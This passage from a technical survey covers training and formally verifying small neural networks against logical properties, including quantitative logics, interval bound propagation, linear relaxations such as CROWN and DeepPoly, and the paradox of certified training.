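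A weak attack explains more than half of this gap. Replacing the DL2 loss with a QLL loss in the attack, with the networks unchanged, reduced attacked satisfaction from 99.8% to 61.8%. The drop was larger for Gödel logic on MNIST, from 94.7% to 0.3%, so the attack used in training those networks was missing almost every failure. When each logic is attacked with its own loss, Gödel logic ranks above QLL on this property, although Marabou could not prove the property in any region for Gödel.

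The rest of the clothing gap is unresolved. The QLL attack found counterexamples for 38.2% of the test pictures, and Marabou disproved the property for 32.4% of the smaller set it checked, so there is no sign of failures that only the verifier could find. Because the attack found failures at a higher rate, some of the 36.6% of regions that Marabou left undecided probably contain failures too. On these averages, the true share of regions where the property holds is between 31.0% and 61.8%.

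On the dice images, Marabou found failures that the better attack missed. The test set has only 68 photographs, and the percentages are consistent with a Marabou run on all of them, which would mean the attack and the proof cover the same images. For networks trained with DL2, the QLL attack found inputs near 35.0% of the photographs for which the network predicted two opposite faces together, while Marabou found such inputs near 82.1%. Even for networks trained with QLL at p = 2, the figures were 1.5% and 15.9%. Marabou left few cases undecided, so time limits can't explain much of the gap. The search during training used only 30 steps and 3 restarts per photograph, and a longer one might find more failures.

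The clearest evidence about clipping comes from the property that the correct digit scores at least 0.7. This property is a single comparison, so the treatment of "and" and "or" doesn't affect the result, and DL2 and QLL differ only in whether they clip. Verified satisfaction is 24.2% with DL2, which clips, and 93.4% with QLL, which doesn't. Signal temporal logic (STL), which doesn't clip either, also reaches 93.4%.

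The improvement in this experiment has two possible explanations. An unclipped score helps the search find failures, and it also makes training widen the margin after the property holds, which can make a proof easier. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues scale the logical loss so that its gradient stays half as large as that of the prediction loss, so it keeps affecting training however well the network already satisfies the property. Searching with the unclipped score but training on the clipped violation could separate the two effects.

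The property is also weak, because adding 10 to every output would satisfy it without changing any prediction. Verified satisfaction of 93.4% therefore does not mean that the labels are stable. When the correct digit had to score highest, QLL's verified satisfaction was only 46.0%. The corresponding figure on Fashion-MNIST was 23.2%.

### How far the results carry

The results vary widely between seeds. For the highest-scoring digit, QLL averages 46.0% with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and DL2 averages 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6. With five runs, DL2's low average and large spread mean that one run reached about 49% and the other four were close to 0, so the best DL2 run did about as well as QLL's average. On clothing and footwear, the standard deviations are 19.0 points for DL2 and 12.3 for QLL at p = 5, but the averages are much further apart.

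Early results can look better than later ones for the same reason. In March 2026, Flinkow and Monahan reported that a softplus version of the new logic reached 100% verified satisfaction on the rule about opposite faces of a die, compared with 51.5% for DL2. They did not report how much the results varied between runs. In the later paper, across five seeds, QLL averaged 69.7% to 82.9%, depending on p, and DL2 averaged 13.5%.

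Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues' results for STL do not support their claim that QLL achieves substantially higher verified satisfaction than every competing logic on every property. STL ties with QLL on the single comparison, and on opposite faces its best average is 82.4%, against 82.9% for QLL. QLL's lead over DL2 is much clearer, but it comes with lower accuracy. On clothing and footwear, accuracy is 87.4% with ordinary training, 86.9% with DL2 and 84.4% with QLL at p = 1.

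Verified satisfaction depends on the region used in training as well as the logic. When the verifier allows pixel changes only half as large as those used in training, DL2's verified satisfaction on clothing and footwear rises from 31.0% to 85.6%, and QLL's on the highest-scoring digit rises from 46.0% to 88.2%. An engineer who needs a proof for a given region may therefore do better to train on a larger one, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

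These results all come from networks with two small convolutional layers. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues call their experiments "purely demonstrative" and say they cannot adequately explain why QLL works as well as it does. The adequacy theorem of Capucci and colleagues does not cover whole regions. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues would like at least a bound that connects the value of the loss to satisfaction, because it could spare them much of the verification, which took almost nine days for all their networks, compared with less than four for training.

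## Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) over-approximates the worst-case violation, whereas sampling and search under-approximate it. IBP takes the whole input box instead of a single input and computes lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer.

### Passing a box through the layers

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a box by its centre μ and its radius r, where rⱼ is half the width of the interval for coordinate j. An affine layer computes y = Wx + b. Write each coordinate of a point in the box as xⱼ = μⱼ + rⱼ·sⱼ, with sⱼ between −1 and 1. Then

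yᵢ = (Wμ + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ·rⱼ·sⱼ.

The sum is largest when every sⱼ has the sign of Wᵢⱼ, which gives Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|·rⱼ, and smallest when every sign is reversed. So the new box has

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for any other increasing activation, such as the sigmoid. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1], then x₁ − 2x₂ has centre −0.5 and radius 1.5. Its interval is [−2, 1], and a ReLU turns that into [0, 1].

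Soundness follows by induction over the layers. Let B₀ be the region R, and let Bₖ be the box computed after layer k. The claim is that for every x in R, the values after layer k lie in Bₖ. This is true for k = 0. If it is true for layer k − 1, the values entering layer k lie in Bₖ₋₁. Both rules give limits that hold for every point of the incoming box, so the values leaving layer k lie in Bₖ. The proof holds for any weights, so the bound is sound at every step of training.

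### From output limits to a loss

For a classifier, Gowal and colleagues build a vector of worst-case outputs ẑ. It contains the lower limit for the score of the right label and the upper limit for every other score. They train on

κ·(cross-entropy at the unmodified image) + (1 − κ)·(cross-entropy at ẑ),

where κ plays the same part as λ in the min-max objective. If the right label has score y_t, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − y_t)), summed over the wrong labels. It rises with every wrong score and falls with the right one. No input in the region can have a higher wrong score or a lower right score than ẑ, so the cross-entropy at ẑ is at least the true worst-case loss.

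Suppose there are two labels, the right score lies in [2, 4] and the wrong one in [1, 3]. Then ẑ pairs a right score of 2 with a wrong score of 3, and the loss is ln(1 + e), about 1.31. At the centres of the two intervals it is 0.31. If no single input produces both extremes, 1.31 overestimates the worst loss in the region. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) at ẑ proves the property for that region, because the exponentials of each wrong score minus the right score then add up to less than 1, so every wrong score must be below the right one.

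Bounding the difference between two scores directly gives a tighter bound than subtracting their separate limits. If the last hidden unit h lies in [0, 10], and the right and wrong scores are h and h − 1, the separate limits only show that the wrong score minus the right score is at most 9 − 0 = 9. Merging the subtraction into the last layer gives (h − 1) − h = −1, which proves that the right score is always higher. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, this merging improved results slightly but consistently. Cross-entropy also gave better verified accuracy than a clipped or softplus loss on each score difference.

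The bound requires only two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centre and one for the radius. This is about as much computation as two forward passes, however large the region is. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with a seven-step PGD search and two minutes with a method based on tighter bounds.

### Where the bound becomes loose

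Each rule is exact for a single unit. The errors come from combining units, because a box does not record which values occur together. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the simplest case, x − x. For x in [0, 1] the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

The same thing happens with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. On [−1, 1], each term ranges over [0, 1], so the calculated upper bound on the sum is 2. The true maximum is 1, because the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. This is the dependency problem, in which the calculation treats terms that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently.

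The spike network has three units that depend on one input. Over the region [0, 1], t runs from −25 to 25, and the calculation goes as follows.

| Unit | Interval before the ReLU | Interval after the ReLU | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(t) | [−25, 25] | [0, 25] | 1 |
| ReLU(t − 1) | [−26, 24] | [0, 24] | −2 |
| ReLU(t − 2) | [−27, 23] | [0, 23] | 1 |

The upper limit on the output is 25 − 2·0 + 23 = 48, but the true maximum is 1. Reaching 48 would require the first and third units to be at their upper limits while the second is at 0. The bound on the violation score is 47.5, and the true worst case is 0.5.

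Splitting the region reduces the error. On [0, 0.50] all three units are off, and IBP gives exactly 0. On [0.54, 1] the output is also 0, but all three units are on, and IBP gives a piece of width w an upper limit of 100w. Proving the property there takes 92 pieces of width 0.005. Five inputs that each needed 92 pieces would require about 6.6 billion pieces in total.

The looseness depends on how a network computes its function. The spike can also be written as

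f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(1 − t)),

with the same number of ReLUs arranged in two hidden layers. The inner units have the intervals [0, 24] and [0, 26], so the expression inside the outer ReLU lies in [−49, 1] and the output in [0, 1], which is exact. Baader and colleagues have a similar pair of networks for a function that falls from 1 to 0. Interval analysis gives [0, 1.5] for one and [0, 1] for the other. Training can therefore tighten the bound without changing what the network computes, at least in principle.

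### Bounds for logical formulas

The atoms of a formula are its individual comparisons, such as "output 1 is at most 5". Let v₁(x), …, vₘ(x) be their violation scores and u₁, …, uₘ sound upper limits on those scores. If a connective C never decreases when one of its arguments rises, then

C(v₁(x), …, vₘ(x)) ≤ C(u₁, …, uₘ) for every x in the region.

A second induction, over the structure of the formula, extends this to nested connectives. On violation scores, "and" is max and "or" is min, and both meet the condition. Negation reverses the order, so a program should first move every "not" down to the atoms, as DL2 does. IBP also supplies the lower limit on v, and the negative of that limit is the upper limit on −v.

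When "and" is translated as max, combining the upper bounds of the parts adds no further error, because the largest value of the max over the region equals the max of the parts' largest values. DL2 translates "and" as addition, and the sum of the separate upper bounds can exceed the largest total because the parts may reach their largest values at different inputs.

The bound on an "or" statement can be loose even when the bound on each part is exact. For example, "x ≥ 0 or −x ≥ 0" holds for every x in [−1, 1]. The violation scores of its two parts are −x and x, each with a maximum of 1, so the bound is min(1, 1) = 1. The true worst case is the maximum of min(−x, x) = −|x|, which is 0. The bound is at most 0 only if one part holds throughout the region, but the statement can also hold throughout the region when different parts hold at different inputs.

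Splitting the region at 0 solves this example because each half then satisfies one part of the formula. A split at 0.1 leaves a violation of 0.1 on the left piece. With some slack in the formula, as in "x ≥ −0.1 or x ≤ 0.1", any split between −0.1 and 0.1 would work. The same problem affects the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" must score below at least one of four other advisories. Without splitting, training on the bound would push the network to score one particular advisory above "clear of conflict" throughout the box, which is more than the property requires.

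The soft maximum in Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) is never below the true maximum, so it is safe for "and". Its soft minimum is never above the true minimum, which makes "or" unsound. For example, if both upper limits are 0.1 and the hardness p is 1, the soft minimum is −0.59, which looks like a proof although both parts may fail. Averaging the exponentials instead of adding them restores soundness, because the soft minimum is then never below the true one. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the same issue for limits on truth values by using two softened minimums, one that never exceeds the exact minimum and one that is never below it.

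### Training on bounds beyond classification

In 2025, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues left it to future work to train on sound bounds for general properties. No published method seems to do this yet for arbitrary formulas with "and", "or" and "not". In the QLL experiments, Flinkow and colleagues use the same formula for training and verification, but they use sound bounds only after training, when Marabou checks the network.

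The closest work comes from control. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains networks to serve as certificates, functions whose values prove something about a system, in this case one with random disturbances. The certificate must meet several conditions over regions of the state space. The method divides the space into cells, computes differentiable bounds on each cell and minimizes an upper bound on each condition's violation. The paper proves that for a certificate that meets the conditions, this loss tends to 0 as the cells shrink, provided the bounds become exact in the limit. It presents the method as applicable to hard constraints of the same form in general, but the networks must be sufficiently smooth, which probably excludes ReLUs.

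*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes training for conditions of the form g(x; θ) > 0 over a set. The method uses linear relaxations, which give tighter bounds than intervals. It trains on boxes instead of points and splits boxes into smaller ones to tighten the bounds further. On a simulated quadrotor, a verifier finished five times faster on a network trained this way than on one trained on counterexamples.

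*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee et al., 2025) applies IBP to variational autoencoders, where an encoder turns the input into a probability distribution over internal codes and a decoder turns a random code from that distribution into an output. Interval bounds on the encoder give a range of possible distributions. The method then finds a box of codes that has probability at least 1 − δ under all of them and bounds the decoder's error over that box. For every input in the region, the error therefore stays below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. A larger box would also be valid but give a weaker bound.

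### How training tightens the bound

The IBP bound always gives a gradient, whereas a gradient search on the spike network gets none from 96% of starting points. The gradient of the upper limit with respect to the three output weights is (25, 0, 23), so a training step lowers the first and third weights. But training on the bound can shrink the weights more than necessary. Halving all the output weights would lower the peak to 0.5 and satisfy the property, but the bound reaches 0.5 only when the weights are 96 times smaller, which lowers the peak to about 0.01. The network could then no longer fit data that required a spike of height 0.5. For the two-layer version of the spike, halving the output weights is enough to bring the bound down to 0.5.

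Real networks do move towards forms that suit the bound. After IBP training, Gowal and colleagues compared the error rates that IBP alone could certify with those from a much slower exact solver. On MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 8.21% and 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 they were 68.44% and 67.96% for changes of up to 8/255, but 55.88% and 49.98% for changes of up to 2/255. (The solver counted unresolved images as errors, so the true gap may be a little larger.)

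To explain this, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains all the outputs, divided by the radius of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. For a network of two linear layers without activations or biases, the two radii are

|W₂W₁|ε and |W₂|·|W₁|ε.

In the first, paths with opposite signs can cancel before the absolute value is taken, but in the second they cannot. To the right of the spike, where all three units are on, the paths contribute 50 − 100 + 50 = 0 to the true slope but 50 + 100 + 50 = 200 to the IBP radius, so the tightness there is 0.

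IBP is exact for every input box of such a linear network if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them that contribute anything have the same sign. Non-negative weights meet this condition, but so do some networks with negative weights. The condition severely restricts the signs in the combined matrix W₂W₁. If the matrix is d × d and no weights are 0, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

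Randomly initialised networks are far from meeting this condition. The sum of d products with random signs grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. So the expected tightness of two linear layers with d units between them is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 units. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. By Mao and colleagues' formula, six linear layers of that width have a tightness below 0.0002, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide. ReLU networks behave similarly, though with two layers their tightness is about √2 times higher.

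This is why training usually starts with small regions. Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start at ε = 0, where the worst-case outputs equal the ordinary outputs, and raise ε slowly to its target. They also lowered κ from 1 to ½, so that the network fitted the data before the loss put more weight on the bound. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original ramp-up took hundreds of epochs, sometimes after a few epochs of ordinary training. They credit Shi and colleagues (2021) with shortening it through batch normalisation, a special initialisation and an added regulariser.

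Shi and colleagues' initialisation scales the weights so that the boxes keep a constant size from layer to layer. This stops the loss from exploding at the start of training, but it cannot raise tightness, because rescaling the weights changes the radii of the true box and the IBP box by the same factor. Any gain in tightness has to come from training. Mao and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, lowering the extra loss due to the region raises tightness or leaves it unchanged, to first order. The theorem assumes that all inputs and outputs have the same tightness and that changes in the weights affect the true box much less than the IBP box. It does not cover the loss on unmodified inputs, and lowering that loss may reduce tightness.

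### What tightness costs

Mao and colleagues also measured tightness on ReLU networks, using very small boxes around each input. The table shows their results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Largest pixel change | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
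| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At the larger setting, the IBP box is almost exact, but accuracy is 27 points lower than with PGD training. On a smaller network, training for tightness reduced even certified accuracy when ε was 0.005 or less, and improved it only when ε was about 0.01 or more. Because training for tightness can reduce accuracy, methods that apply intervals to only part of the region, or give them less weight, often do better.

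IBP reduces accuracy more on harder data. Gowal and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and changes of up to 1/255. The error rate on unmodified images rose from 48.84% with ordinary training to 84.04% with IBP, and IBP verified only 6.13% of the images.

Extra width helps more than extra depth. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. The share kept rising with width, though by smaller and smaller amounts. One reason is that narrow layers inflate boxes. Suppose the data lie in a randomly oriented k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. One linear layer can compress them to k numbers and a second can restore them perfectly, but IBP multiplies the box's radius by about 0.64k on average, which is a factor of 32 for k = 50.

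### What interval-provable networks can express

The loss of accuracy could be a failure of training, or it could mean that accurate networks with tight interval bounds do not exist. Baader and colleagues' 2019 theorem rules out the second explanation in one sense. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and let δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval on every box B in that set satisfies

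[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP interval ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. Since f can itself be a trained network, any network has a near-copy for which IBP is almost exact. The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each one from small bumps on a grid. Clipping keeps each slice's output between 0 and its own height, and only four slices can add to the error.

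The construction is far too large to use. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activations, but its construction also grows exponentially. The paper shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists. If a program could quickly convert any network into one with nearly exact intervals, a single IBP pass would then estimate the original network's output range. For outputs in [0, 1], that estimation problem is hard for every tolerance below ½ and trivial for larger tolerances, including ½ itself.

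Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a result that seems to contradict the first theorem. Their result applies to three points on a line, such as −2, 0 and 2, with alternating labels. A classifier can be robust around these points at every radius below 1, the radius at which the regions would touch. But for any ReLU network that classifies the points correctly, there is some valid set of regions for which IBP cannot prove robustness.

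The two theorems differ in the order of their quantifiers. For any fixed radius below 1, there is a gap between the regions, and a network with a small enough δ is provable at that radius, but no single network is provable at all those radii. Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the poor accuracy of provable networks. This explanation is weak for image benchmarks, which fix the radius in advance, unless the regions of different classes touch or overlap.

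Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. If points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart, and there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them, there is no such network that interval bounds can prove robust at radius α. At α = 0.5, nine points are enough to rule out a proof, although a network with one hidden layer can classify them robustly. Units that switch on for one point stay on for all the points further along, so their errors accumulate, as they do to the right of the spike.

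Exact bounds on every box are possible only for some functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show that ReLU networks can express every monotone piecewise linear function of one input with exact IBP bounds. Their building block is a ramp that rises from 0 to β between x₀ and x₁:

β − ReLU(β − β/(x₁ − x₀)·ReLU(x − x₀)).

The inner ReLU cuts off values below 0, and the outer one cuts off values above β. Adding rising ramps keeps the bounds exact because they all reach their maximum at the upper end of the interval.

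Mirman and colleagues proved that no network computing |x|, or any other function that switches between increasing and decreasing, has exact interval bounds on every interval. The two-layer spike makes this switch at its peak. Its upper bound is exact on every interval, but on [0.51, 0.53] its lower bound is 0, while the true minimum is 0.5. Checking a property like f(x) ≤ 0.5 requires only the upper bound.

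With two or more inputs, even max(x, y) has no ReLU network with exact IBP bounds on every box. For example, if max is written as y + ReLU(x − y), IBP gives an upper bound of 2 on the unit square, where the true maximum is 1. Because max never decreases when either input increases, evaluating it directly at the inputs' upper limits gives the exact upper bound. A program that bounds logical formulas should therefore apply max and min directly to the bounds of the atoms instead of building them out of ReLUs.

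## Linear relaxations, and why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Linear relaxations reduce the dependency problem that makes interval bounds loose. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines, so the bound on the output becomes a linear function of the input, and terms that depend on the same input can cancel.

### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies in [l, u]. If u ≤ 0 the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0 it is always z. Both cases are linear, so only a unit with l < 0 < u, called an unstable unit, needs a relaxation.

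A ReLU is convex, so the straight line joining the two ends of its graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), lies above it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This line has slope u/(u − l). Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, since λz ≤ z when z is positive and λz ≤ 0 when z is negative. The two extreme choices, 0 and z, form a triangle with the upper line, which is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −l·u/(u − l), or 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1] and 12.5 for [−25, 25].

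For x in [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by its true maximum of 1, whereas intervals gave 2. The first term is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (−x + 1)/2, so their sum is at most 1.

### Substituting back to the input

For a deeper network, a program applies these lines from the output backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
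2. To get an upper bound, replace each unit by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Collect terms, which gives a linear function of the previous layer, and repeat until only the inputs are left.
4. Maximise that function over the box by setting each input to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

Each replacement can only raise the expression, so the result is sound. CROWN and DeepPoly, which are mathematically identical, both work this way.

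On the spike network, t runs from −25 to 25. The first and third units have positive output weights, so they take their upper lines, 0.5t + 12.5 and 0.46t + 11.5. The middle unit has weight −2 and takes a lower line λ(t − 1). Together,

f(x) ≤ 0.96t + 24 − 2λ(t − 1).

With λ = 0, the right side reaches 48 at t = 25, which is no better than intervals. With λ = 0.48, the terms in t cancel and the bound is 24.96 for every t. With λ = 1, the bound is 52, which is worse than intervals.

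CROWN and DeepPoly set λ to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. The middle unit's input runs from −26 to 24, so they set λ to 0 and get 48. DeepZ, another relaxation, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Here that slope is 24/50 = 0.48, which happens to be the best choice.

Wong and Kolter derived the DeepZ bound from linear programming in 2018. Their method lets each unit's output take any value inside its triangle and maximises the network output under those constraints. In the dual of this linear program, every constraint has a multiplier. If y is the output of the middle unit of the spike, the relevant constraints are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ t − 1. Multiplying them by 1 − λ and λ and adding gives y ≥ λ(t − 1), so choosing the multipliers means choosing the slope of the lower bound. Any choice gives a sound bound on the network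 output, and the tightest such bound equals the optimum of the linear program, again 24.96. Wong and Kolter skip the optimisation and fix λ at u/(u − l), so that one backward pass gives the bound.

The triangle itself therefore cannot do better than 24.96 on this network, whose true maximum is 1. CROWN can even do worse than intervals. On the two-layer version of the spike, where IBP gives exactly 1, CROWN sets the lower slope to 0 for one inner unit and to 1 for the other, and its upper bound comes out at 25. (A program that computes both can keep the smaller.)

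### What the bounds cost

The lines require limits l and u for every hidden unit. CROWN finds them by running a backward substitution for each unit in each layer, so the computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden limits from interval arithmetic and substitutes backwards only from the output, so the computation grows linearly with depth. Kaulen and colleagues describe loss fusion, which reduces computation further by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each score difference.

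*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) includes training logs that allow a rough comparison of GPU time on small convolutional networks. With the same gradient-free optimiser, an epoch with CROWN-IBP took about 2.5 to 3 times as long as one with IBP, and an epoch with DeepPoly took 24 to 40 times as long.

### Which functions have exact bounds

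Baader and colleagues also asked which functions ReLU networks can compute such that a relaxation tighter than intervals gives exact bounds on every box. The answers for piecewise linear functions of one input are as follows.

| Relaxation | Functions it can bound exactly |
|---|---|
| Intervals | monotone |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | monotone or convex, others unknown |
| Triangle | monotone or convex, others unknown |
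| Several units of a layer jointly | all |

Exact bounds are possible for convex functions because a sum of ReLUs with positive weights can represent each of them, up to a linear term. The sum of the upper lines meets the function at both ends of the interval, and a convex function has its maximum at an end. The triangle's precision also depends less than DeepPoly's on how the network computes the function. For example, if the network computes |x| as −x + 2·ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the triangle still gives the correct minimum of 0, but DeepPoly with a lower slope of 0 gives the bound −x, which falls to −1. A convex function with k bends can be written in 2ᵏ such ways, and the triangle is exact for all of them. Baader and colleagues suggest that there could therefore be more good networks to find when training with tighter relaxations.

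With two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for max(x, y). If we write the function as y + ReLU(x − y), its upper bound on the unit square is y + (x − y + 1)/2. This reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1 and the interval bound is 2. Every other ReLU network for max has the same problem. Near some point on the diagonal x = y, each unit either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Baader and colleagues show that such a network simplifies to y + ReLU(x − y) without loosening its triangle bounds, and the bounds for that formula are inexact however small the box is.

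Joint relaxations enclose several units in one convex shape. Enclosing all three units of the spike at once gives a maximum of exactly 1, because a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on the smallest convex shape around it. But this works for only one layer at a time. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a network whose first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the first layer's outputs. The true minimum is 1. Any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), so the relaxed minimum is at most 0.

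They prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, even when the relaxation treats all units in a layer jointly, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove it. Adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLUs that leave the function unchanged does make a joint relaxation exact, as does splitting the region. Adding ReLUs cannot always make a relaxation exact if it treats one unit at a time, and the max function is a counterexample.

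These theorems are about bounds that are exact on every box, which training doesn't need. The earlier result that any continuous function has a network with almost exact interval bounds also holds for every strictly tighter relaxation. So the limits on exact bounds cannot explain why training with a tight relaxation would produce a worse network than training with intervals.

### The paradox of certified training

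One would expect a tighter bound to make a better loss, because training wastes less effort on failures that no input produces. If one relaxation is never looser than another, its best possible weights provably let it verify at least as many regions. The weights that verify the most regions under the looser relaxation verify at least as many under the tighter one, and the tighter relaxation's own best weights do at least as well.

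Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that tighter relaxations often train worse networks. They trained networks with five relaxations and verified each network with the same relaxation used to train it. One relaxation, hBox, is strictly tighter than IBP because it handles linear layers exactly, though it still uses interval limits for unstable ReLUs. The table gives the networks' verified satisfaction on MNIST, where the property is that the correct label scores highest. The tightness column summarises how much each relaxation could verify on an ordinarily trained network, over a range of region sizes.

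| Relaxation | Tightness | Dense network, ε = 0.1 | Dense network, ε = 0.3 | Convolutional network, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 89.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 88.4% | 57.0% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 90.6% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5% | 64.2% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 91.6% | 57.3% | 70.2% |

At ε = 0.3, IBP does best on both networks. hBox does worse than IBP even though, by the theorem, its best weights are at least as good, so training must have failed to find them. At ε = 0.1, the paradox does not appear on the dense network. DeepZ verifies three points more than IBP there and is also more accurate on unmodified images, at 98.3% against 94.8%.

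IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP on the dense network is also doubtful. Jovanović and colleagues repeated only the IBP runs, using other random seeds. IBP's 74.0% is the best of ten runs that average 70.7%, which is almost the same as the result of CROWN-IBP's single run. On the convolutional network, IBP averages 86.1%, so its lead there is real.

A relaxation that is tight on ordinary networks can also be loose on networks trained with interval bounds. On the IBP-trained dense network, IBP verified 74.0% of images at ε = 0.3, while DeepZ and CROWN verified at most 25.5%. The two-layer spike showed the same reversal.

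Tight bounds can help early in training. CROWN-IBP usually starts with the tighter bound and shifts gradually to plain IBP as the region grows. This hybrid reached 77.9% on the dense network at ε = 0.3 and 86.6% on the convolutional one.

### Jumps and bumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. They illustrate discontinuity with a network that has a single weight w and outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1. When w is at most 0, CROWN uses a lower slope of 0 and finds that minimum. As soon as w exceeds 0, it switches to a slope of 1 and the bound becomes w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0. If training starts at w = 0.2 and maximizes this bound, the gradient points towards larger w, and the bound does not reach 1 until w = 1. Decreasing w by 0.2 would also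 have raised the bound to 1.

IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps, but DeepZ is highly sensitive, meaning that its bound can rise and fall many times as the weights change. If training shifts the first layer's weights along a line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear in the size of the shift. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) has weights in its denominator, and each layer multiplies such fractions together. The formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 5.4 billion for a network with five linear layers of 100 units. This is a worst case and doesn't measure how uneven the loss is near the weights reached during training.

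Their most controlled test deliberately loosens IBP. One version widens every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount. Other versions widen them by less, but the amount jumps as the weights change. At one setting, the fixed version verified 80.0% of MNIST images on average over four runs. A version with few jumps verified 81.8%, and the one with the most jumps verified 57.0%. Frequent jumps therefore harm training, while occasional ones do less harm than the fixed version's extra looseness.

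The explanation is weaker for the ranking as a whole. CROWN-IBP has both flaws and DeepZ only one, yet CROWN-IBP did better on all six combinations of data set and network in the main experiments. With three properties and five relaxations, one could find some explanation for almost any ranking. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between the properties varies with the setting. They also picked the networks that best showed gradient descent getting stuck, so their plots of it are only illustrations.

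### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and bumps cause the paradox, removing them should let tight relaxations win. Balauca and colleagues tried this by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and averaging the loss L:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if L does not grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local minima less sharp. A σ that is too small leaves the bumps in place, and one that is too large flattens the loss and moves its minima.

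The paper estimates the gradient of the averaged loss in two ways. PGPE draws pairs of opposite weight changes, e and −e, compares the losses they produce, and sums the changes, each weighted by its loss difference. It doesn't require the gradient of the bound, but 256 samples cover only 128 directions at a time in a network with thousands of weights. RGS computes ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights and averages them, which only doubles the computation per training step.

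The table shows verified satisfaction of the same property, measured with a complete verifier. CNN3 has 5,000 to 7,000 weights, and CNN5 has 166,000 on MNIST and 281,000 on CIFAR-10.

| Data, ε and network | IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with PGPE | DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, CNN3 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |
| MNIST, 0.1, CNN5 | 95.82% | 95.95% | – | 97.15% |
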